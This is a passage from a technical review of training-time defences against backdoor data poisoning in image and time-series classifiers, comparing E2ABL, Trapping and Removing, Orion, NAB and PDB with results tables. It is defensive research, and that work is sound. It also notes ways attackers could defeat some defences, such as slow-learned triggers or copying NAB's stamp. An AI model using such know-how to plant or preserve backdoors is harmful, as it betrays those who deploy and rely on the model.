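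Finally, the score assumes that the loss falls faster on poisoned samples than on nearly all the others. Zhao and Wressnegger found that how fast a network learns a backdoor depends on the trigger, and they had to tune ABL's loss threshold separately for different attacks. E2ABL is less exposed to this problem because it ranks samples against each other and has no fixed threshold. But its score gives most weight to the first few epochs, so an attacker who knows this has a reason to choose a trigger that the network learns slowly. Jiang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack.

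### Time series and later work

E2ABL was also meant for time series, such as heart recordings or motion-sensor data, and Jiang and colleagues believed it was the first backdoor defence for time-series models. They again used ResNet-34, this time to classify each series as a whole, and tested three attacks on three datasets. Two of the attacks were versions of TimeTrojan, FGSM and DE. The third, TSBA-B, uses a generator network to give each series its own trigger.

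| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, ABL | ASR, E2ABL | Clean accuracy, ABL | Clean accuracy, E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDigits | 92.40% | 9.44% | 6.52% | 81.53% | 82.90% |
| ECG5000 | 91.00% | 4.23% | 3.07% | 92.40% | 95.73% |
| UWave | 92.64% | 6.34% | 5.69% | 86.70% | 90.66% |

On time series, E2ABL lowered ASR by 1.58 points on average compared with ABL and raised clean accuracy by 2.89 points, so the gain is mostly in accuracy. TSBA-B was the hardest attack to defend against on every dataset, with ASRs of 16.89%, 8.60% and 14.64%. As with Dynamic on images, the attack whose triggers vary from sample to sample succeeded most often.

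In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) name E2ABL as a representative defence for time-series classification but object that it takes no explicit account of temporal structure. They study forecasting, where a model predicts future values, and adapted 13 defences to that task, including ABL but not E2ABL. On a traffic dataset, ABL scored 0.49 and 0.51 against two attacks, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit. In one model they examined, the losses on poisoned and clean samples converged within the first few epochs, which removes the signal that ABL relies on. E2ABL also relies on early losses, and its relabelling step would not work for forecasting because a forecast has no classes from which to choose the best alternative to the target class.

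Hu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Control through Causal Inference*, raise a different problem with anti-backdoor training: existing methods usually fail to give triggered inputs their correct labels. ASR doesn't reveal this, because it measures only how often triggered inputs receive the attacker's target label. Jiang and colleagues measured how often E2ABL recovers the true labels of poisoned training images, but not how often the finished model classifies triggered test images correctly. To address this problem, Hu and colleagues train a model on each image together with an indicator of whether it carries an attack. During use, the indicator always marks the input as clean, so that the model responds as it would without the trigger.

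## Trapping and Removing: a side branch that is discarded after training

E2ABL has to identify which samples look poisoned, and its main head trains on any poisoned samples it misses. Other defences train on the whole dataset with its original labels, without trying to identify poisoned samples. Before training, they prepare a part of the network where the backdoor is likely to form, and they discard that part afterwards.

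### Trap and Replace

*Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) splits an image classifier into a stem, which contains most of the layers, and a light classification head. In WideResNet-16-1, the head is the last two convolutional layers and the fully connected layer. A temporary second head redraws the input image from the stem's features, and all three parts are trained together on the poisoned data. Suppose that data includes frog images stamped with the attacker's patch and labelled "aeroplane". If the stem gave these images the features of aeroplanes, the temporary head could not redraw the frogs. The stem therefore keeps the frogs' own features, and the link from patch to "aeroplane" forms in the classification head. After training, the defender removes the temporary head, resets the classification head to random weights and retrains it on clean images while the stem stays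 fixed.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average ASR from 97.95% to 4.75%, compared with 10.27% for ABL. Neither step works alone. Against one faint trigger, ASR was 99.99% when Wang and colleagues retrained the classification head without the redrawing task, 99.96% when they used the redrawing task without retraining the head, and 0.72% when they did both.

The method needs a clean reference set, and retraining on this small set lowers accuracy. With 2,500 clean images, average clean accuracy was 82.93%, compared with 88.54% without a defence. With 500 images, it was 77% in the one attack tested. The head must also be the right size. With only the final layer in the head, ASR stayed above 96% in all four attacks tested, while with five layers, clean accuracy fell to about 75%.

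### A branch beside the main layers

Trapping and Removing (TR; Zhu et al., 2026) needs no clean images because the part it discards does not have to be replaced. That part, the trap, is the shortcut branch, which runs parallel to the main layers, so the network is complete without it.

In TR, the side branch has one block for each point where the main network halves the height and width of its feature maps. Each block contains a single 3×3 convolution that also halves the height and width, with as many output channels as the main network has at that point. The branch therefore has two blocks for WideResNet-16-1 and three for ResNet-18. Because the channel counts match, both paths end in feature vectors of the same length, which go into the same classifier.

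Each block also contains spatial attention. A small convolution computes a map $M$ with one value for each position in the image, and the block multiplies its features by $\mathrm{ReLU}(M)$, which is zero wherever $M$ is negative. This is meant to make the branch quickly concentrate on a patch that always appears with the same label.

TR depends on the branch learning the backdoor before the main layers do, as the two-layer branch did in the early-training experiment. Zhu and colleagues also plotted the features of both paths after one epoch of that experiment, under BadNets. Most poisoned samples formed one tight cluster in the branch but were scattered in the main layers, often near their true classes.

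To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared the size of the gradients reaching the two paths' class scores. At random initialisation, the ratio was about 1 for both clean and poisoned samples, so the branch had no initial advantage. Over the next six epochs, it stayed near 1 for clean samples but rose above 20 for samples poisoned with BadNets and above 1,000 for those poisoned with SIG. They explain that gradients from a shared trigger add up across a batch, while those from varied clean images partly cancel, and that the attention map amplifies the branch's advantage.

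The loss itself also favours whichever path gets ahead. During training, the network's prediction is a weighted mixture of the two paths' predictions,

$$P(x)=w_o\,P_o(x)+w_h\,P_h(x),\qquad w_o+w_h=1,$$

where $o$ stands for the original layers and $h$ for the honeypot, as the paper calls the branch. The classification loss is the cross-entropy of the mixture, $-\log P_y(x)$. With the weights held fixed, the gradient at the original path's class scores is its ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $w_oP_{o,y}/P_y$, the path's share of the probability on the label. Suppose that the branch gives a stamped frog a probability of 0.9 for "aeroplane", the main layers give 0.1, and the weights are equal. The main layers' share is 0.05/0.5, so they receive a tenth of the usual push towards "aeroplane".

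Zhu and colleagues state that, despite this head start, the deeper path eventually learns the backdoor too unless something prevents it. The rest of TR is meant to prevent this.

### Weighting by uncertainty

The branch also learns some easy clean images in the first epochs. If the branch keeps them, the deployed network loses them. TR therefore sets the weights separately for each image, using the entropy of each path's prediction, $E(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$. Entropy is zero when a prediction is certain and about 2.3 for an even guess among ten classes. The weights are

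$$w_o=\frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)},\qquad w_h=\frac{E(P_h)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)}.$$

The less certain path gets more weight, the opposite of what one would do to get the best prediction. For example, suppose the branch already recognises an ordinary frog, with 0.9 for "frog" and 0.1 for "cat", while the main layers are undecided at 0.5 each. The entropies are 0.325 for the branch and 0.693 for the main layers, so $w_h=0.32$ and $w_o=0.68$. The mixture gives "frog" a probability of 0.63, and the main layers contribute 54% of it. With equal weights, they would contribute only 36%. The rule thus gives the main layers more of the training signal on images that the branch has already learned.

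It does the same for a stamped frog that the branch confidently labels "aeroplane", so the main layers learn the backdoor from the extra signal. Used alone, the weighting makes the problem worse.

### Four losses that keep the paths apart

After one epoch with only the classification loss, TR adds four more loss terms. They apply to every sample, because TR never classifies any as poisoned. The names below are descriptive, with the paper's symbols in brackets.

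- The feature loss ($L_{dpf}$) is the cosine similarity between the two paths' feature vectors for the same image. Minimising it makes the vectors point in different directions, so that the main layers do not copy the branch's features.
- The prediction loss ($L_{dpp}$) is minus the distance between the two predictions. It is needed because the shared classifier could otherwise adapt until two quite different feature vectors both led to "aeroplane".
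- The exclusion loss ($L_g$) uses averages from the previous epoch. For each label, TR stores each path's mean feature vector, called a prototype. The loss pushes each path's features away from the other path's prototype for the label on file, which keeps the main layers from taking over what the branch learned an epoch earlier.
- The inertia loss ($L_h$) pulls the branch's features towards the branch's own prototype, so that it goes on learning in the direction it has already taken.

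The feature and prediction losses only require the paths to differ at that moment. If the branch failed to call a stamped frog an aeroplane, the main layers could do so and satisfy both losses. This is most likely with complex triggers, which the branch takes several epochs to learn, and the exclusion and inertia losses are there for that case. The full objective is

$$L=L_c+L_g+L_h+L_{dpf}+\alpha L_{dpp},$$

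with $\alpha=1$ on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, $\alpha$ starts at 2 and falls to 1 over the first 50 of 200 epochs.

For a stamped frog image, the branch at first predicts "aeroplane" with high confidence, so the main layers carry most of the weight. The classification loss pulls them towards "aeroplane" while the prediction loss pushes them away, which makes their prediction less certain and raises their weight further. Because the inertia loss holds the branch in place, the main layers shift to some other class. As their confidence in that class grows, their entropy falls and the weight moves to the branch, whose "aeroplane" prediction now satisfies the classification loss.

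The main layers have to learn most clean images themselves, because the branch soon labels almost everything "aeroplane" with high confidence and its clean accuracy drops to 10%. A clean image of a frog, for example, gets nearly all its weight from the main layers. Real aeroplanes are harder to learn, because the branch labels them correctly and the prediction loss pushes the main layers towards a different label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class was 84.4% with TR and 90.8% for a model trained on clean data. No other class lost more than 2.8 points.

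### The trigger still has an effect

Zhu and colleagues give the final predictions for one BadNets sample. The branch assigns a probability close to 1 to the target class, "aeroplane". The main layers assign an even higher probability to class 8, which is "ship" in CIFAR-10, although the picture does not show a ship. The losses stop the main layers from predicting "aeroplane" but do not train them to predict the correct class.

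This appears to be common, judging by the attack success rates. Under BadNets and SIG, TR's rate on CIFAR-10 is 0.00%, so essentially none of the roughly 9,000 triggered test images were classified as "aeroplane". Ordinary errors alone would account for about 90. A rate this far below the ordinary error rate means that the deployed layers have learned to treat the trigger as evidence against "aeroplane". An attacker could no longer choose the answer but might still be able to cause a wrong one by adding the patch. Zhu and colleagues do not report accuracy on triggered images, which would show whether this happens.

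### Results against ten attacks

Zhu and colleagues tested TR on the six attacks introduced earlier and four newer ones: DataFree and DUBA, which use false labels, and Narcissus and PCBA, which use correct ones. The usual poisoning rate was 10%. For SIG and CL, they poisoned half of the target class, because poisoning a tenth of it gave ASRs of only 48% and 2%, respectively, without a defence.

They compared TR with ten other defences. Three were fine-pruning, Neural Attention Distillation and ABL. Another four, ASD, V&B, PIPD and ESTI, try to separate poisoned from clean data. Of the remaining three, DBD divides training into stages, CBD applies causal theory, and PDB plants a defensive backdoor. The table gives averages over the ten attacks for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The second column is the amount of clean or seed data each method uses, as a share of the training set.

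| Defence | Clean or seed data | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.50% | 94.54% |
| Fine-pruning | 5% | 91.66% | 20.63% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 5% | 88.64% | 10.31% |
| ABL | none | 83.65% | 28.22% |
| DBD | none | 88.02% | 21.15% |
| CBD | none | 84.67% | 34.73% |
| ASD | 0.2% | 91.33% | 20.52% |
| V&B | none | 92.92% | 4.32% |
| PIPD | none | 91.25% | 5.31% |
| PDB | 10% | 81.70% | 1.50% |
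| ESTI | 1% | 91.22% | 11.82% |
| TR | none | 93.44% | 0.44% |

TR's main advantage is that it did not fail badly against any of the ten attacks. ESTI had an ASR of 0% against seven of them but 92.32% against SIG, and V&B had an ASR of 25.62% against Narcissus. TR's highest ASR was 1.86%, against WaNet. PDB came closest to TR on average ASR, but its clean accuracy was almost 12 points lower.

The pattern was similar on the smaller WideResNet-16-1, where TR's average clean accuracy was 89.40%, compared with 89.78% for the undefended models. ABL's scores against BadNets on this network match those published in 2021 to the second decimal, so they were probably copied. On GTSRB with the same network, TR reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 91.29% to 0.07%, while the best of the four other defences tested reduced it to 2.70%. TR's clean accuracy was 96.14%, compared with 96.90% without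 a defence. On CIFAR-100, its ASR averaged 0.01% over five attacks.

TR also has no suspect set that heavy poisoning could overflow. Zhu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50%, and ASR stayed near zero in most cases. Higher rates even help, because the branch learns the trigger sooner. But clean accuracy fell for WaNet above 30% and for Dynamic above 40%. In these experiments, both attacks add cover samples, which make up another 20% and 10% of the data respectively, so little ordinary data is left at such rates.

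### Vision transformers

For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, the branch is a transformer with half as many blocks. Zhu and colleagues tested three model sizes on ImageNet-1k, which contains 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes. At a 10% poisoning rate, TR lowered ASR from 97–98% to 0.76% on the smallest model, 0.61% on the middle one and 0.08% on the largest. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points on the smallest model and barely changed on the other two. At a 1% rate, the attack worked only on the largest model, where TR reduced ASR from 97.02% to 1.26%.

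These tests are easier than those on CIFAR-10. The model starts out clean and already able to classify ordinary images, and the attacker poisons only the fine-tuning data. The main layers have little left to learn except the backdoor, which the branch absorbs quickly. Even a single-block branch held ASR to 2.69%. The only attack tested was BadNets, so the results don't show how TR would do against a harder trigger. They also don't cover transformers trained from scratch.

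### Removing one part at a time

On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-16-1, Zhu and colleagues left out the added losses in various combinations. The table gives ASR.

| Added losses | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | SIG | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.91% | 98.46% | 92.92% | 85.86% | 76.80% | 90.79% |
| All but prediction | 96.84% | 97.72% | 92.04% | 83.24% | 75.82% | 89.13% |
| All but feature | 0.00% | 0.00% | 82.81% | 65.13% | 73.37% | 44.26% |
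| All but exclusion | 99.69% | 0.00% | 83.64% | 66.72% | 0.00% | 50.01% |
| All but inertia | 0.00% | 0.00% | 83.84% | 83.67% | 80.94% | 49.69% |
| All four | 0.00% | 0.01% | 1.33% | 1.06% | 0.00% | 0.48% |

(The mean without the exclusion loss comes from the five scores in its row. The paper prints 30.07%, which does not match them.)

Adding a side branch and removing it after training does not by itself lower the attack success rate (ASR). The mean ASR is 90.79%, compared with about 89% for undefended models under the same five attacks. The branch learns the backdoor, but the main layers learn it too.

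The defence also loses most of its protection against WaNet and Dynamic when one part is removed or resized. Leaving out any one loss raised ASR above 80% for WaNet and above 65% for Dynamic. Changing the branch from two blocks to one or three had a similar effect, with ASR of about 80% for WaNet and between 65% and 86% for Dynamic. Zhu and colleagues think that the smaller branch never captures these triggers properly, while the larger one captures them quickly but is then so confident that the entropy rule keeps sending poisoned samples to the main layers. Removing the attention maps raised ASR to 81% for WaNet and 88% for Dynamic. It made no difference against BadNets, even though the explanation for the maps best fits its fixed patch.

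A defender would not notice such a failure. Clean accuracy stayed between 88% and 91% in every row of the table, whether or not the defence worked, and nobody can measure ASR without knowing the trigger. The same problem affects the choice of $\alpha$. On GTSRB, some attacks succeeded until $\alpha$ reached 2, while on CIFAR-10, SIG succeeded at any value above 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting the branch when new attacks appear, but this helps only defenders who have the attack to test against.

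TR's rule for sizing the branch also worked on other networks. With branches sized by this rule for ResNet-18 and its variant PreActResNet-18, ASR was below 2% for WaNet and below 1% for Dynamic. TR has no similar rule for setting the weight $\alpha$.

Against BadNets, the entropy rule gave 89.83% clean accuracy and 0% ASR, and no fixed weight came close. Fixed weights between 0.5 and 0.7 for the main layers kept ASR at 0% but left accuracy at about 82%. A weight of 0.8 raised accuracy to 85.09% and ASR to 47.70%, and 0.9 raised them to 88.71% and 92.28%. Swapping the entropy rule's two weights, so that the more certain path gets the larger one, still gave 88.78% accuracy and 0% ASR. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the weights vary from image to image, and only about a point of accuracy from favouring the uncertain path.

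### Attackers who know about the branch

Zhu and colleagues tested TR against three adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker had the clean data and knew the network's architecture but could not control training. In each attack, the attacker optimised faint triggers on a surrogate model. The first attack was designed to keep the network uncertain about poisoned samples, the second to stop the branch from learning them, and the third to give them features similar to those of clean images. TR held ASR to 0%, 0.01% and 1.90% respectively.

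In the second case, the attack had worked on the surrogate, lowering the branch's ASR to 56%. When TR trained a new network from random weights, the branch again absorbed the poisoned samples first, because the triggers had been fitted to the surrogate and did not transfer. This is good evidence that TR withstands those three attacks, but weaker evidence that it would withstand triggers that are hard for any network to learn. Of the attacks tested, WaNet and Dynamic come closest to that, and they are also the ones that succeed when any part of TR is missing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that optimised attacks with greater semantic complexity may be hard for the branch to capture, and leave them to future work.

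### Side networks on a finished model

Extra exits can also protect a model that someone else has already trained. *Orion* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attaches small classifiers, called side nets, at evenly spaced depths of a backdoored network and trains them on a clean reference set of 1% of the training data, while the network's own weights stay fixed. At test time, Orion flags an image if the side nets disagree strongly with the network's final answer, keep changing their prediction from one depth to the next, or are confident in a different class. The threshold lets 95% of clean reference images pass, so about one ordinary input in twenty would raise a false alarm.

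On CIFAR-10, Orion's F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was at least 96% for all six attacks. The best of three earlier detectors scored 10% on one of these attacks, which disguises triggered images in the network's final features. Screening added 1.7 milliseconds per image. Orion can also predict the original label by a vote among the side nets whose output differs from the final answer. The predicted label was correct about 80% of the time for BadNets, Blend and WaNet, but only 20% for TaCT, an attack whose trigger works on just one source class.

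Huang and colleagues conclude that backdoors take effect in the deep layers, while TR finds that a shallow path learns them first. These findings seem to conflict because the two methods use different training data. TR's branch trains on stamped frogs labelled "aeroplane" and can learn that link in its own weights. Orion's side nets train only on clean images, so they don't learn to connect the patch with aeroplanes, and they classify stamped frogs as "frog" until the main network's deeper features have changed. When an attacker trained a model to keep its shallow and deep predictions consistent, Orion's F1 score was 6.7% with the attacker's side nets but 97.2% with side nets that the defender had trained on separate clean data.

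## Non-Adversarial Backdoor: relabelling in preprocessing with the model unchanged

ABL, E2ABL and TR all change the loss, and E2ABL and TR also add parts to the network during training. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, 2023) changes neither the loss nor the network. In its method, Non-Adversarial Backdoor (NAB), the defender relabels suspected images, a small part of the training set, and marks them with a small pattern before training. The pattern works as a second trigger that cancels the effect of the attacker's trigger.

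### Stamping and relabelling

Liu and colleagues call the defender's pattern a stamp. In their experiments it is a black square of 2×2 pixels in the upper left corner. In the running example, where 5,000 of 50,000 images carry the attacker's patch and the label "aeroplane", NAB works as follows:

1. The defender runs a detector of any kind and takes the 5% of images that look most suspicious, which is 2,500.
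2. A labeller looks at each of these images and gives it a pseudo-label.
3. If the pseudo-label differs from the label on file, the defender stamps the image and replaces the label. If the two agree, the image stays as it was.
4. The defender trains the network on the edited dataset in the usual way.
5. Once the model is in use, the defender stamps every input before it reaches the network.

Suppose the attacker has patched an image of a frog and labelled it "aeroplane". The detector flags it and the labeller returns "frog", so the defender adds the black square and relabels the image "frog". The training set then contains up to 2,500 images like this one, with both the patch and the square and a label other than "aeroplane", and at least 2,500 with only the patch, still labelled "aeroplane". To fit both groups, the network has to learn that the patch means "aeroplane" unless the square is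 also present. When the attacker later submits a new patched frog, the defender's software adds the square and the network classifies the image as "frog".

The training loss now has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]}_{\text{clean loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_b}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]}_{\text{attack loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde y)\sim D_s}[\ell(f_\theta(x),\tilde y)]}_{\text{defence loss}}$$

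Here $D_b$ contains the poisoned samples without a stamp, and $D_s$ contains the stamped images with their new labels $\tilde y$. (The printed formula includes all the poisoned samples in the second term, although the procedure removes the stamped ones.) Ordinary training on the edited dataset reduces all three terms at once, and the network ends up with two backdoors.

NAB can work with an incomplete detector because it doesn't have to prevent the attacker's backdoor from being planted. When Li and colleagues relabelled 1% of a poisoned dataset without adding a stamp, the model still learned the backdoor from the remaining poisoned samples. NAB allows this, and the defender only needs enough examples to plant a second backdoor. Attackers have shown that a modest number is enough.

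Once the model is in use, clean images are stamped too, although the network saw few stamped clean images during training. Liu and colleagues expect the stamp to have little effect on clean images. Their saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the output, support this, since the stamp strongly affected the output on patched images and had far less effect on clean ones. But none of the stamped poisoned images is labelled "aeroplane", so the network could also learn to treat the stamp as mild evidence against aeroplanes. Under BadNets, clean accuracy fell by 0.73 points. If the whole loss came from real aeroplanes, accuracy on that class would have fallen by about seven points. Liu and colleagues suggest stamping some clean images without relabelling them as a general way to protect clean accuracy, and this should help here.

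### Two labellers

Liu and colleagues tried two ways of producing pseudo-labels. The first uses a classifier trained on images with verified labels, which make up 5% of the training set. The second uses a network trained by self-supervision, which learns features from the images without their labels, so false labels cannot distort those features. Each class has a centre in the feature space, and a suspected image gets the label of the class with the nearest centre. On CIFAR-10 the second method's labels were more accurate, but the defender has to train an extra network.

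The main comparison used the labeller trained on verified data, with ABL's loss as the detector, so NAB had 2,500 verified images that ABL did not. NAB doesn't seem to depend on these images. In a separate comparison over four attacks, NAB with nearest-centre labels averaged 93.63% clean accuracy and 0.67% ASR, compared with 92.22% and 1.34% for DBD, which also uses self-supervised training.

### Results, and the errors that ASR leaves out

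The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for CL, where the attacker poisoned a quarter of the target class, or 2.5% of the dataset. The last two columns cover triggered test images. The first of these gives the share that NAB classifies correctly, and the second gives the share that it either classifies correctly or rejects when the defender adds an optional filter.

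| Attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, NAB | ASR, NAB | Triggered images correct | Correct or rejected, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.99% | 93.26% | 0.93% | 72.10% | 99.14% |
| Blend | 94.09% | 93.18% | 0.29% | 72.47% | 99.68% |
| Dynamic | 94.29% | 93.75% | 0.24% | 65.38% | 99.67% |
| WaNet | 93.06% | 90.36% | 0.67% | 79.51% | 99.15% |
| CL | 94.66% | 91.63% | 0.48% | 75.28% | 99.33% |
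| Average | 94.02% | 92.44% | 0.52% | 72.95% | 99.39% |

Without a defence, the ASR averaged 99.45%. ABL reduced it to 2.67% with a clean accuracy of 90.04%, even after Liu and colleagues added a fine-tuning stage to improve its accuracy. Neural Attention Distillation had an ASR of 3.90% and a clean accuracy of 89.00%. NAB did even better on the larger ResNet-50, with an ASR of 0.19% and a clean accuracy of 93.01%, about one percentage point below the undefended models. Liu and colleagues suspect that a larger network has more room for the second backdoor.

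With NAB, about 27% of triggered images still get a wrong label, even though the ASR is only 0.52%. ABL and Neural Attention Distillation classified more of these images correctly (86.86% and 82.45%). NAB does worse on this measure because it trains the network to give stamped poisoned images their pseudo-labels, many of which are wrong.

To catch these cases, the defender runs each input through the network twice, once with the stamp and once without, and rejects it if the two predictions differ. The attacker's backdoor still works when the stamp is absent, so the network classifies a patched frog as "aeroplane" without the stamp and usually as something else with it. The filter rejected 94.37% of triggered images. It also rejected 3.39% of clean ones, but the network would have misclassified most of these anyway, and 91.71% of clean images were both accepted and correctly classified. The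 filter requires a second pass through the network for every input.

### Why poor labels can be good enough

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, only 46.64% of the labeller's pseudo-labels were correct under BadNets, 38.90% under Blend and 42.34% under WaNet. NAB still reduced the average ASR from 99.61% to 0.87%, while clean accuracy fell only from 64.42% to 62.81%. ABL had a lower ASR of 0.23%, but its clean accuracy was also lower, at 58.18%.

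The poor labels did little harm because the detector was almost perfect on this dataset, so nearly all of them went to poisoned images. Labelling errors damage clean accuracy only when they coincide with detection errors. If 90% of the 2,500 flagged images are poisoned and 60% of the pseudo-labels are correct, about 150 of the 250 clean images get the label they already have and stay unstamped. Only the other 100 enter training with a stamp and a false label, and training on these makes the network misclassify stamped clean images.

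Liu and colleagues tested this by setting both error rates artificially under BadNets, WaNet and CL. Clean accuracy stayed high as long as either the detector or the labeller was accurate. The ASR depended mainly on the detector, and accuracy on triggered images depended mainly on the labeller. Even random pseudo-labels created the defensive backdoor. In the main results, detection was weaker against WaNet because the attack's cover samples led ABL's loss to flag more clean images, and clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

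Against clean-label attacks, unlike other attacks, NAB needs incorrect pseudo-labels, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If the labeller correctly returns "aeroplane" for a patched aeroplane, the pseudo-label matches the label on file and the defender leaves the image unstamped, so a perfect labeller would disable NAB completely. E2ABL gets incorrect labels by forbidding the target label, whereas NAB relies on the labeller's mistakes. NAB still held CL to 0.48%, probably because the perturbations that CL adds to confuse the victim's network also confuse the labeller.

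### Flagging too few samples

The defender must decide how many images to flag without knowing how many the attacker poisoned. Liu and colleagues varied both numbers, using nearest-centre labels and SPECTRE, a detector based on feature statistics. The table gives the ASR for the Dynamic attack.

| Share of data flagged | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
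| None | 99.64% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 1.06% | 28.99% | 53.71% | 82.17% |
| 5% | 0.82% | 0.39% | 0.46% | 0.64% |
| 10% | 0.87% | 0.42% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

When 10% of the data is poisoned, flagging 1% of the data leaves at least nine unstamped poisoned samples for every stamped one, and the attack succeeds more than half the time. Flagging 5% reduces the attack success rate to 0.46%. For BadNets, the rate is 61.96% with 1% flagged and 1.19% with 5% flagged.

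Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to the gap between the two rates, but the absolute number of stamped samples seems to matter as well. With 1% flagged and 5% poisoned, the defender can stamp at most a fifth of the poisoned samples, or up to 500, and the ASR is 28.99%. With 5% flagged and 20% poisoned, the share is only slightly higher, at most a quarter, but that is up to 2,500 samples, and the ASR is 0.64%.

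Flagging too many samples lowers clean accuracy. When only 1% of the data was poisoned and the defender flagged 10%, at least nine in ten flagged images were clean, and accuracy under the Dynamic attack fell from 94.71% to 90.66%. Still, a defender who is unsure how many to flag should flag more, because they can use checked images to detect a loss of clean accuracy but not a backdoor that still works.

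### Several targets, and a less successful rerun

NAB does not assume a single target label. Liu and colleagues tested all-to-all attacks, in which the false label depends on the original class. On ResNet-18, NAB reduced the ASR from 93.37% to 2.66% for BadNets and from 90.12% to 1.48% for Blend, while clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. Results were again better on ResNet-50, with ASRs of 1.28% for BadNets and 1.19% for Blend.

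Wei, Zha and Wu (2024) got much worse results when they ran NAB as a baseline for their own method in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*. Across four all-to-all attacks at a 5% poisoning rate, NAB only reduced the ASR from 79.94% to 77.09%. This is probably because they used a different detector. Liu and colleagues had used one that flags implausible labels, whereas Wei and colleagues used ABL's loss to find samples that the network learns early. In an all-to-all attack, a patched frog might be labelled "horse" and a patched cat "deer". The network cannot fit those labels until it can tell frogs from cats, so these samples are no easier to learn than clean ones.

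In the rerun on CIFAR-10, with one target label and seven attacks, NAB had an average ASR of 11.71% and a clean accuracy of 86.61%. Nearly all of that ASR came from BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colour levels in an image and dithers the result. BPP's ASR was 76.94%, while each of the other six attacks was below 2.2%. On GTSRB, the average ASR was 37.81%.

NAB failed in Wei and colleagues' rerun on Tiny-ImageNet with a fine-tuned vision transformer, where it had an average ASR of 99.25% and a clean accuracy of 30.96%. Under BadNets, the stamp lowered clean accuracy, with the same network classifying 73.60% of clean images correctly without it and 28.88% with it. Wei and colleagues blame poor detection combined with poor relabelling, which Liu and colleagues had warned about. ABL's ASR in this experiment was 98.52%, which also suggests that its loss-based detection missed the poisoned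 samples. A pretrained network fits many clean images almost immediately, so low loss early in training is weak evidence of poisoning. Researchers with a rival method have little incentive to find the best detector for NAB, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't pick the best one either.

### What stays in the model

Liu and colleagues say that the defence works "without any modification to the standard end-to-end training pipeline", which is accurate for the run that produces the deployed network. Before that run, the defender has to build a detector and a labeller, and both usually require training other networks. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured 3,679 seconds for NAB and 919 for ordinary training, and they attribute the longer time to NAB's use of self-supervised training. They class NAB among the methods that need complex changes to training, which reasonably describes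 the whole procedure but not the final run.

A more serious drawback is that the backdoor remains after training. Liu and colleagues state that their defence "does not actually mitigate the attacker's backdoor", and their plots of the network's features show patched images clearly separated from clean ones when the stamp is absent. Anyone who runs the network without the stamp therefore has a model with a working backdoor. This could easily happen if the defender publishes the weights, or if another team fine-tunes them for a new task without knowing about the black square.

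NAB therefore leaves the architecture and the final training run unchanged but changes how people have to use the model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, sorts the defences by what the defender controls: the data before training, the training itself, the finished model or the inputs at run time. A defender using NAB must control both the data and the inputs, and the defence fails if the person preparing the data or the person running the model forgets to add the stamp.

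The stamp must also stay secret. An attacker who knew about it could add the black square to some of the patched images and label them "aeroplane". The network would then train on images that carry both marks and the label "aeroplane", and the attacker will produce the same combination of marks at test time. The threat model gives the attacker no access to the training process, but a fixed black square is easy to copy once anyone describes it.

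### Proactive Defensive Backdoor

Wei and colleagues' Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB) uses neither a detector nor a labeller. It plants a defensive trigger using clean images, so the defender doesn't have to find the poisoned samples. But the defender needs a clean reference set, which in most of their experiments is 10% the size of the training set, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10.

The defender copies the clean images, adds a defensive trigger to each copy and shifts its label to the next class, so that

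$$h(y)=(y+1)\bmod K,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes from 0 for "aeroplane" to 9 for "truck", with "frog" as 6 and "horse" as 7. A frog with the defensive trigger therefore gets the label "horse". Training minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{def}}}\big[\lambda_1\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda_2\,\ell(f_\theta(\tau(x)),y)\big],$$

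where $D$ is the whole suspect dataset, $D_{\text{def}}$ holds the marked copies with their shifted labels, and $\tau$ adds random noise to make the defensive backdoor more robust. Both weights are 1, and the network sees each marked copy five times per epoch. In use, the defender adds the trigger to every input and shifts the answer back by one class, so "horse" becomes "frog".

The trigger is a 7×7 square near the edge of the image with a pixel value of 2, on a scale where real images run from 0 to 1. An attacker who supplies ordinary image files cannot reproduce it, which removes the weakness of NAB's black square. Under BadNets, clean accuracy rose from 48.75% with a 1×1 trigger to 86.08% with a 3×3 trigger and 91.08% with a 7×7 trigger. Placing the trigger in the centre of the image lowered accuracy by about four points because it covered the object.

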